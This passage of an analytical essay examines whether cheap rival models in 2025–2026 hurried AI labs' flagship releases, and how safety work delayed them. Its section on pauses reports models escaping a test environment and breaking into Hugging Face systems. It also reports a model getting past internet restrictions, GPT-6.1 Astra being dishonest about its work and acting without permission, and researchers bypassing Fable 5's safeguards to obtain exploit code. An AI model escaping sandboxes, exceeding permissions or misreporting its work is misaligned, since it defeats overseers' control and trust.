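If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 in the week of 15 December, Gemini 3 brought the release forward by four to eight days. If Schwarzer is right, it didn't change the date. Some evidence suggests a much larger shift. VentureBeat mentions industry reports that OpenAI was developing a model called Garlic for early 2026, and treats it as a later model than GPT-5.2. But The Information reported that Garlic was GPT-5.2's internal name, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking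 with a lot of garlic. If Garlic was GPT-5.2 and was planned for early 2026, OpenAI released it at least three weeks early. That seems less likely, because customers were already testing GPT-5.2 in November.

After Gemini 3, OpenAI had a reason to deny being in a hurry. It faced lawsuits and criticism for rushing models to market despite safety risks, so admitting that it had rushed another would have been awkward. After R1, in January 2025, it had the opposite incentive, and Altman promised faster releases because that would reassure customers. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself.

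Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. That suggests the date mattered to OpenAI's managers, although staff probably want more time before many launches. It seems most plausible that the release moved forward by between zero and about eight days. This is the best case so far of a rival's model leading a company to release its flagship earlier, though the rival's model wasn't a cheap one.

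Hall also pointed out that OpenAI took three months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 but would take less than one to reach GPT-5.2. The actual gaps were 97 and 29 days. The shorter gap does not by itself show that OpenAI hurried, because the company works on several models at once. Simo said OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months, so it must have started well before it released GPT-5.1.

If the code red sped up any flagship, it was probably one released after GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson said the directive applied to ChatGPT as a product, not solely to new models, so much of the extra effort may have gone into the app.

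### DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. These releases should be a better test of the effect of a low price. Taboga cites a developer's estimate from that summer that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.5 were released too close together for us to learn much from their timing. If V4 came first, it was by at most 22 days. Ho estimates that a laboratory needs about three months to train a model with a newly learned method, so V4 could have affected GPT-5.5's launch date but not its training. If GPT-5.5 came first, OpenAI could only have been reacting to the expectation of V4. That is possible, since rivals had been waiting more than a year for DeepSeek's next major model, and a laboratory that wants the attention for itself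 has more reason to hurry before a competitor's launch.

OpenAI's April release of GPT-5.5 needs no special explanation, because the company was already releasing a major model every month. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April.

DeepSeek's prices won customers from American laboratories. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Releasing a flagship slightly earlier would have been unlikely to win Lindy back.

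### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot said it would publish the weights. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

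Taboga argues that K3 was not a cheap model in the way that R1 was. He compares list prices with what it cost to run all the tests in the index:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
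| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas R1's had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview's. Running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less than running them on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete them, while the median model used about 63 million. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison.

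Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model with a near-frontier price. This slightly overstates the price, because a customer who switched from Fable 5 to K3 would have paid 57% less for the same tests. But Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 were much cheaper still, so K3 was remarkable mainly for its capability.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3, and it immediately ranked first on the index. Taboga describes it as one of the competitive responses to K3. He calls K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 but later writes that it scored higher than Opus 4.5. Both can be true, though Opus 4.5 was an older model and the reference to it may be a mistake. Opus 4.8 is the more useful comparison because Anthropic's customers could get about the same score from K3 for a third less.

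Eight days is far too short to train a model like Opus 5, so Anthropic must have finished or nearly finished it before K3 came out. K3 could therefore have led Anthropic to release Opus 5 earlier, but not to develop it faster. We don't know what release date Anthropic had planned before 16 July, so we can't say whether it moved the release up by three weeks, three days or not at all.

There are reasons to think it was small. Anthropic's Fable 5 already outscored K3, so Moonshot had not taken the lead from Anthropic. OpenAI had also opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 15 days before Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than both K3 and Opus 4.8. If a rival model did make Anthropic hurry, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more capable and more expensive than K3, is at least as likely to have been the reason.

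### Could a leader learn from K3?

Some of K3's abilities may have come from Anthropic or OpenAI, which would leave those companies less to learn from it for their later flagships. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the areas where K3 later had its strongest reported results. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied that it had trained K3 on such data.

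Taboga gives a reason to expect that a model trained only on another's answers will be weak at long tasks. Suppose the imitator departs from what its teacher would do with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one departure over *T* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

If a model trained by imitation has a 1% chance at each step of departing from the behaviour it learned to copy, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. After a departure, the model faces a situation that its training data may not cover, and it can make further mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes, so the model can often recover from them.

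If K3 were a pure imitation, leading laboratories would therefore have less reason to rush out a flagship, because customers with long, difficult jobs would stay with them. But K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects. Either Moonshot did much more than imitate, or imitation works better than this argument suggests. If Moonshot did more, K3 may have contained something worth copying, but it came too late for Opus 5.

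### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices offer another way to see whom a new model threatens. Taboga compares closing prices over the days when markets seem to have reacted to each release:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
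| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3. After R1, investors mostly sold companies that make chips or build data centres, because they thought AI might need less computing power than expected. After K3, other Chinese laboratories had the heaviest losses. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until then. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges because neither company had gone public, fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%.

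Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as one more credible supplier at existing prices. Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed because they offered similar models without a large business around them. Besides models, American laboratories sell coding tools that customers use every day, and banks and hospitals want a supplier they can hold liable. In mid-2025, closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although open ones reached roughly 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price.

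If investors were right, K3 put more pressure on Zhipu and MiniMax than on Anthropic. An analyst who looks only at American flagships could miss the largest changes in release schedules.

However, share prices are only a rough guide to release decisions. Meta's shares rose after R1, even though R1 threatened Llama more than it did any other American model. Investors may have expected cheap AI to cut Meta's costs, which would have helped the company whatever happened to Llama. Other news also moved prices in both periods. Companies were reporting earnings, and in July 2026 investors were already reassessing chip makers and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This news could have made the declines larger or smaller, so Taboga doesn't treat the declines even as an upper limit on either model's effect.

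### Do laboratories keep finished models in reserve?

Opus 5 appeared so soon after K3 that some commentators suspected Anthropic had been holding it back until a rival released a model. Taboga found no public evidence confirming that American laboratories do this, and the timing of Opus 5 alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic did. A laboratory that releases a new model every month or two will have a finished one in testing much of the time. GPT-5.2, for example, spent several weeks with customers before its launch. If a rival releases a model during those weeks, the laboratory's next flagship will follow quickly even if its schedule doesn't change.

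To show that a laboratory was holding a model in reserve, one would need evidence that the model was ready, that the laboratory could have served it safely to customers, and that it still waited until a rival acted. Anthropic's delay of Mythos doesn't meet this standard.

Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro and then shelved it, which is evidence against the idea, at least for Google. Amar Ujala lists eleven models that Google released in 2026 up to 18 November, and Gemini 3.5 Pro isn't among them. After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released a series of smaller Flash models until Gemini 4 Argon came out in October. Its new model around the time of K3 was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was fast and efficient but not a flagship.

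Google therefore had no new top model when GPT-5.6, K3, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out. It had plenty of money and an enormous user base, so if it had kept a strong model in reserve, that summer would have been a good time to release it. Competition may even have been one reason Google didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro. A model that would have looked impressive in the spring could have looked mediocre by August, and a laboratory may prefer to wait for its next generation rather than launch a flagship that is already behind.

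The three largest American laboratories also made their next major releases at very different times after K3: Anthropic after 8 days, OpenAI after 49 days with GPT-6 Astra, and Google after nearly three months with Argon. These dates probably depended much more on how far along each company was with its own work than on anything Moonshot did.

### The price war of 2026

Cheap models had a clearer effect on prices. By July, running the Intelligence Index on Grok 4.5 or GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as running it on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many businesses were also examining their AI bills more closely. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 at a promotional price, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were in an all-out price war by September.

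Anthropic and OpenAI released their cheaper models that month, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, within hours of each other on the 22nd. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and OpenAI described Sol as a version of Astra for everyday work.

Nolan notes that neither company's release was a major step up in capability. OpenAI had launched Astra 19 days earlier, and customers now got models that were nearly as useful for many tasks and cost much less. The companies could release such models while calling for slower progress at the frontier, as both had done earlier that month.

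Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. OpenAI credited better inference (running a trained model) and better caching (which avoids processing the same text twice). This is compatible with a price war, because efficiency lets a company cut prices further and competition limits how much of the saving it can keep. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune that AI labs were also cutting prices on their most expensive models, which made it harder for them to profit from AI.

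The launches on 22 September were only a few hours apart, so neither company could have built its model in response to the other's. One might have moved its announcement to keep its rival from getting all the coverage, but this would have changed the release date by days at most.

### The flagships of November

The next cluster of releases came in November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Meta also announced Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive tasks, on the 9th. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that it cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

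With so many launches, it is easy to find one that looks like a response to another. TecAdmin describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's answer to the other laboratories. Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember, seven days after Carbon, and one day after Qwen4-Max, which cost about a ninth as much as Astra per output token. Someone who believed that cheap models make rivals release flagships sooner could pick out Qwen4-Max and conclude that OpenAI had responded to it within a day.

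OpenAI had almost certainly finished GPT-6.2 Astra before any of these dates. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported on 2 November that GPT-6.2 Astra already accounted for 19.8% of activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a customer's usage records. The article isn't very reliable, since it also announced a Claude Fable 5.5 and the model Anthropic released a week later was Fable 5.2. But OpenAI did release a model called GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the article appeared, which makes that part of the leak credible. OpenAI also needed a replacement for GPT-6.1, which it had held back in September, so it had a good reason to launch soon whatever its rivals did.

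Even the order of the November flagships is uncertain. The article in 凤凰网 said Carbon had taken the lead a few days before 2 November, over a week before the release date TecAdmin gives. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and "moved past" Carbon, which suggests Carbon already had a score. Google may have given some users early access. If so, Fable 5.2 could have been a response to Carbon, although the general release dates suggest that Carbon followed Fable 5.2.

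The prices fit a response to rivals much better than the dates do. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI chose the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies could have set these prices independently, but OpenAI more plausibly matched Anthropic, since it could change a price the night before a launch. Google offered Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, after which both prices would double.

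OpenAI also advertised its new flagship on cost. It claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) points out that the two models cost the same per token, so the cost difference may come from how many tokens each used or from the test conditions, which OpenAI chose. OpenAI excluded nine tasks on which a backup model had replaced Fable 5.2.

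## How far do safety testing, pauses and government review limit an earlier release?

Before a laboratory can sell a newly trained model, it has to test the model, build safeguards against any dangerous abilities it finds, and sometimes satisfy the US government. A rival's release can tempt the laboratory to hurry this work. But in 2026 safety problems delayed several flagships by weeks, and no rival's release seems to have brought one forward by as much.

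### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and how it should respond if it finds them.

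OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning had let the company develop better models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. For each new frontier model, staff first run automated tests and compare the results with scores, fixed in advance, that indicate possible danger. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can clear the model, decide that it has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, such as biological experiments or tests by outside experts.

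OpenAI uses two risk thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model, which limits how far it can bring the release forward. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too, so this threshold can also limit how much OpenAI speeds up development.

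Competition can shorten some of these steps more easily than others. Automated tests mostly need computing power, so OpenAI can finish them sooner by using more chips. It can test an earlier version of the model while training continues, although the finished model may behave differently. It can also reuse safeguards from previous releases, and it expects most releases to need few new ones. But more chips don't make a biological experiment run faster, and outside experts need time to find problems the company missed. OpenAI can therefore release a small update within days of finishing it, but it probably can't release the first model with a new dangerous ability that quickly unless it skips work its own framework calls for.

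Once testing is short, a laboratory also gains less by cutting it further. Skipping five days of tests could bring a release forward by only five days, compared with up to six months for a laboratory that tests for that long. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI had already cut most of its testing time by April 2025.

Competition may have been one reason for the cut, but not necessarily the only one. GPT-4 was a new generation, while some later models were smaller steps that may have needed fewer new tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, which left less to test under the framework.

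### What the safety frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

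A cheap rival model would meet these conditions only if it were both dangerous and poorly protected. This is most plausible for an open-weight model near the frontier, because people can run it without the developer's monitoring. Even then, OpenAI would save only the time it would have spent building the safeguards it dropped.

A rival could also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A poorly protected rival could therefore make it easier for the group to approve a release without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. The conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the rival would not apply, because they belong to the separate provision on lowering safeguards. It is unclear how much this effect matters in practice, and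 OpenAI's September account of its decision to release Astra mentions neither provision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties delays to competitors more directly. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has different commitments for different competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
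|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
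| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Most flagships so far would not have met that standard, so they would not have triggered the first promise, whatever their competitors were doing.

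Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because the declaration could force it to do costly safety work or even pause.

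A rival model nearly as capable as Anthropic's could therefore free the company from its promise to wait, even if the rival's developer was careless about safety. The policy's terms on competitors don't define a significant lead in months. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a closed rival would usually end Anthropic's lead before a cheap open-weight one did.

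Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause even when it hasn't promised to, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The six-week delay to pre-training that Amodei announced in November seems to be an example of a pause it hadn't promised, since he described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

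### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order also delayed Anthropic's flagship. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

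The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then trained a filter, called a classifier, that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

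ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to work more closely with the government, including by giving it access to models before release. This could lengthen testing for later flagships or prevent another interruption after launch. The government had already asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, which delayed general access by about two weeks.

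The suspension came too late to change Fable 5's release date, but it shows how a laboratory could lose the time it gained by hurrying. A laboratory that cut safety work to launch seven days early would lose days on the market, on average, if this raised the chance of a 19-day suspension by more than 7/19, or about 37 percentage points. A suspension would also annoy customers, so a smaller increase might deter the laboratory. But if the added risk is only a few percentage points, the early launch could still look worthwhile.

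### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled flagship

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI paused work in its research systems that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

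In early August, OpenAI found that its Astra model, which was not involved in the break-in, had made significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion about the model the night before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

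OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement. It had never published a planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were a delay. If OpenAI had planned to launch after 7 August, its work from that date on delayed Astra by at most 27 days. The earlier training pause could have added to the delay.

OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. It could do this because it had started on the safeguards before it was sure the model needed them, as its framework allows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to prepare outside testers by giving them guidance and security measures for handling Astra's more dangerous abilities.

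The new monitoring adds about 20% overhead and could also slow every later training run. OpenAI requires it whenever its strongest models use tools in reinforcement learning. If a 60-day run consisted entirely of this work and the monitoring ran on the same chips, the run would take 60 × 1.2 = 72 days. If half of the run were monitored, it would take 66 days. OpenAI could avoid the delay by adding chips, but that would leave fewer for other projects.

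On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Within about a week of the incident, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't need to repeat pre-training.

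OpenAI had reportedly planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but cancelled it, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. OpenAI may have been developing GPT-6.2 anyway, in which case cancelling GPT-6.1 did not necessarily delay it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases. A model now has to pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work and another before its public release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access. These are standing requirements, so they could affect flagships long after the pauses of 2026.

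### How the delays compare with the gains

These delays look long compared with the time laboratories may have gained by responding to rivals. OpenAI may have released o3-mini up to seven days earlier because of R1, and GPT-5.2 up to about eight days earlier because of Gemini 3.

| Event in 2026 | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US government's request on GPT-5.6 | general access | about 2 weeks |
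| Suspension of Fable 5 | access after launch | 19 days |
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in | reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Safety work on Astra from 7 August | release | up to 27 days |
| OpenAI's halt from 20 September | training and evaluation | 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | the next flagship | 17 to 47 days |
| Anthropic's security and alignment work | pre-training of its next model | at least 6 weeks |

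Delays from safety testing, pauses and government review can overlap, so adding them up can overstate their combined effect. A two-week pause in training delays a flagship by two weeks only if nothing else is holding up the release. If staff still need a month to prepare safeguards, they could keep working during the pause, and the release date might not change.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. Companies have reasons to publicise a delay for safety and to deny that they rushed a launch, so delays are probably easier to find than releases that were brought forward. Competition may have kept the delays short, too. If OpenAI had faced no serious rival, it might have tested Astra for two months instead of releasing it 27 days after the warning. In that case, competition would have brought the release forward by about a month, even though Astra still came out later than OpenAI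 had planned.

Safety problems therefore probably changed flagship release dates more than cheap rivals did in 2026, but the figures can't show how long the delays would have been without competition.

### Would cheap followers undermine a slowdown?

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that laboratories should let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of progress, and seek international cooperation. A month earlier, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were slowing some releases, but Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "neither is stopping".

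One objection to a pause is that developers of open-weight models would keep working and catch up. The same dangerous abilities would arrive only slightly later, in models with weaker safeguards, while the more careful laboratories would lose customers and money for safety research. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause whether or not competitors did.

The suspension of Fable 5 gives the objection some support. Anthropic said its tests showed that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers had reported. If so, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline, at least for that task. But Anthropic ran these tests while trying to get its flagship back on sale, so it had an interest in the result.

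The further followers are behind the frontier, the longer leaders could slow down before followers catch up. If open-weight models are four months behind and keep improving at the same pace, a six-week delay to the leading flagships would close about a third of the gap, and three such delays in a row would close all of it. But followers also learn from leaders, so they would probably slow down too if the frontier stopped moving, though nobody knows by how much.

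A laboratory that slows down alone has more to fear from rivals with closed models than from those with open-weight models, because the closed ones are usually nearer to it in capability. Developers of cheap models are a bigger problem for a joint slowdown, because American laboratories could agree to wait for each other but couldn't make DeepSeek or Moonshot wait. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, which would face this problem if it asked its members to delay models.

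One reply is that a leading laboratory can wait until a rival catches up. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, thezvi proposed that Anthropic hold back new models at the Opus and Mythos levels until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol or another company plausibly caught up with Opus 5.5. The leader would lose some sales during such a pause but wouldn't have to fall behind. Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google's Carbon may already have been ahead by then. If so, a closed rival rather than a cheap follower would have ended the pause.

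Another reply is that some delays are worthwhile whatever other companies do. OpenAI needs to stop its models from breaking out of its research systems even if DeepSeek releases a better model the next day. It also has commercial reasons not to sell a model that misleads its users. Altman called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 a normal decision, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

These replies seem stronger than the objection for delays of a few weeks. OpenAI paused training in the summer while Anthropic continued, and Anthropic delayed pre-training in November even though cheap models near the frontier were already on sale. In Gan's model of racing, rivals also barely respond to a small change in one laboratory's pace. The objection is more serious for a slowdown of four months or longer, because an open-weight model could catch up in that time and the laboratories would have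 to decide whether to keep waiting.

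## Are flagships arriving faster, and are cheap models the reason?

OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only 392 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Cheap models became much better and more common over the same period, but they may not be why OpenAI sped up, because the intervals at its two closest competitors don't follow the same pattern. The table shows the days between the first models of successive generations, mostly using release dates listed by Epoch AI.

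| Company | Generations | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 | 1,020, then 877, then 392 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, 3, 4, 5 | 233, then 448, then 383 |
| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3, 4 | 364, then 342, then about 330 |

Google has started a new generation every 11 or 12 months since 2023, and Anthropic's shortest interval between generations was its first. If cheap models were pushing every leading laboratory to release flagships faster, we would expect the intervals at all three companies to have shrunk noticeably.

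OpenAI's intervals also depend heavily on how it names its models. If it had released o1 as GPT-5 in December 2024 and still called Astra GPT-6, the last two intervals would have been 644 and 625 days. We need a measure that doesn't depend on names to tell whether flagships are arriving faster.

### Measuring the pace by capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. It uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should get a score of

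1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145. Going from a capability of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

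Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume any particular rate of progress. But laboratories can train their models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, their scores may understate how far cheap models are behind the frontier.

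By this measure, GPT-4 remained the best model for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead from then until June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but in Epoch AI's September data, eight of those changes were OpenAI replacing its own model rather than a rival overtaking it.

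Many of the leads were also tiny. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by the same amount, but a typical score is uncertain by two or three points either way. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results, and this can change which model led. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 in its summer data, but Fable 5 was ahead by September.

Eleven models set records between January 2025 and August 2026. If we count only records that beat the last counted one by at least 2 points, six remain, or about one every 100 days. That is still much faster than in GPT-4's time, but only about half the rate of one every seven weeks.

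### The pace rose before R1

The record score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. R1 came out nine months after that change. A later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, dates the faster trend to OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, four months before R1, and puts the rise since then at a roughly steady 14 points a year.

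The record rose by 16.5 points in the twelve months before R1 and by 12.4 points in the twelve months after it. There is no sign of the steeper line we would expect in 2025 if R1 had made laboratories develop models much faster. The smaller rise doesn't show that R1 slowed anyone down, because the first figure is high due to the jump to reasoning models.

Forecasts for 2025 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year, starting from what models could do in late 2024. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two, too high on one and too low on two. If cheap models had caused a large and unexpected acceleration, the median should have been too low on most of the benchmarks. But some people may have answered after R1 came out and taken it into account.

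The straight line can't rule out small effects. Releasing a model a week early would put the record only about 0.3 points above the trend for that week, while record models typically fall up to 3 points above or below the trend, equal to 11 weeks of progress. Cheap models might also have prevented a slowdown, and the line would look the same.

Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the record at 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, or about 19 points a year since GPT-5's release. But on 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, and GPT-4's score fell from 126 to 122, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the new method.

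### Other explanations for the faster pace

Reasoning models are the best-supported explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: the index, METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual programming tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

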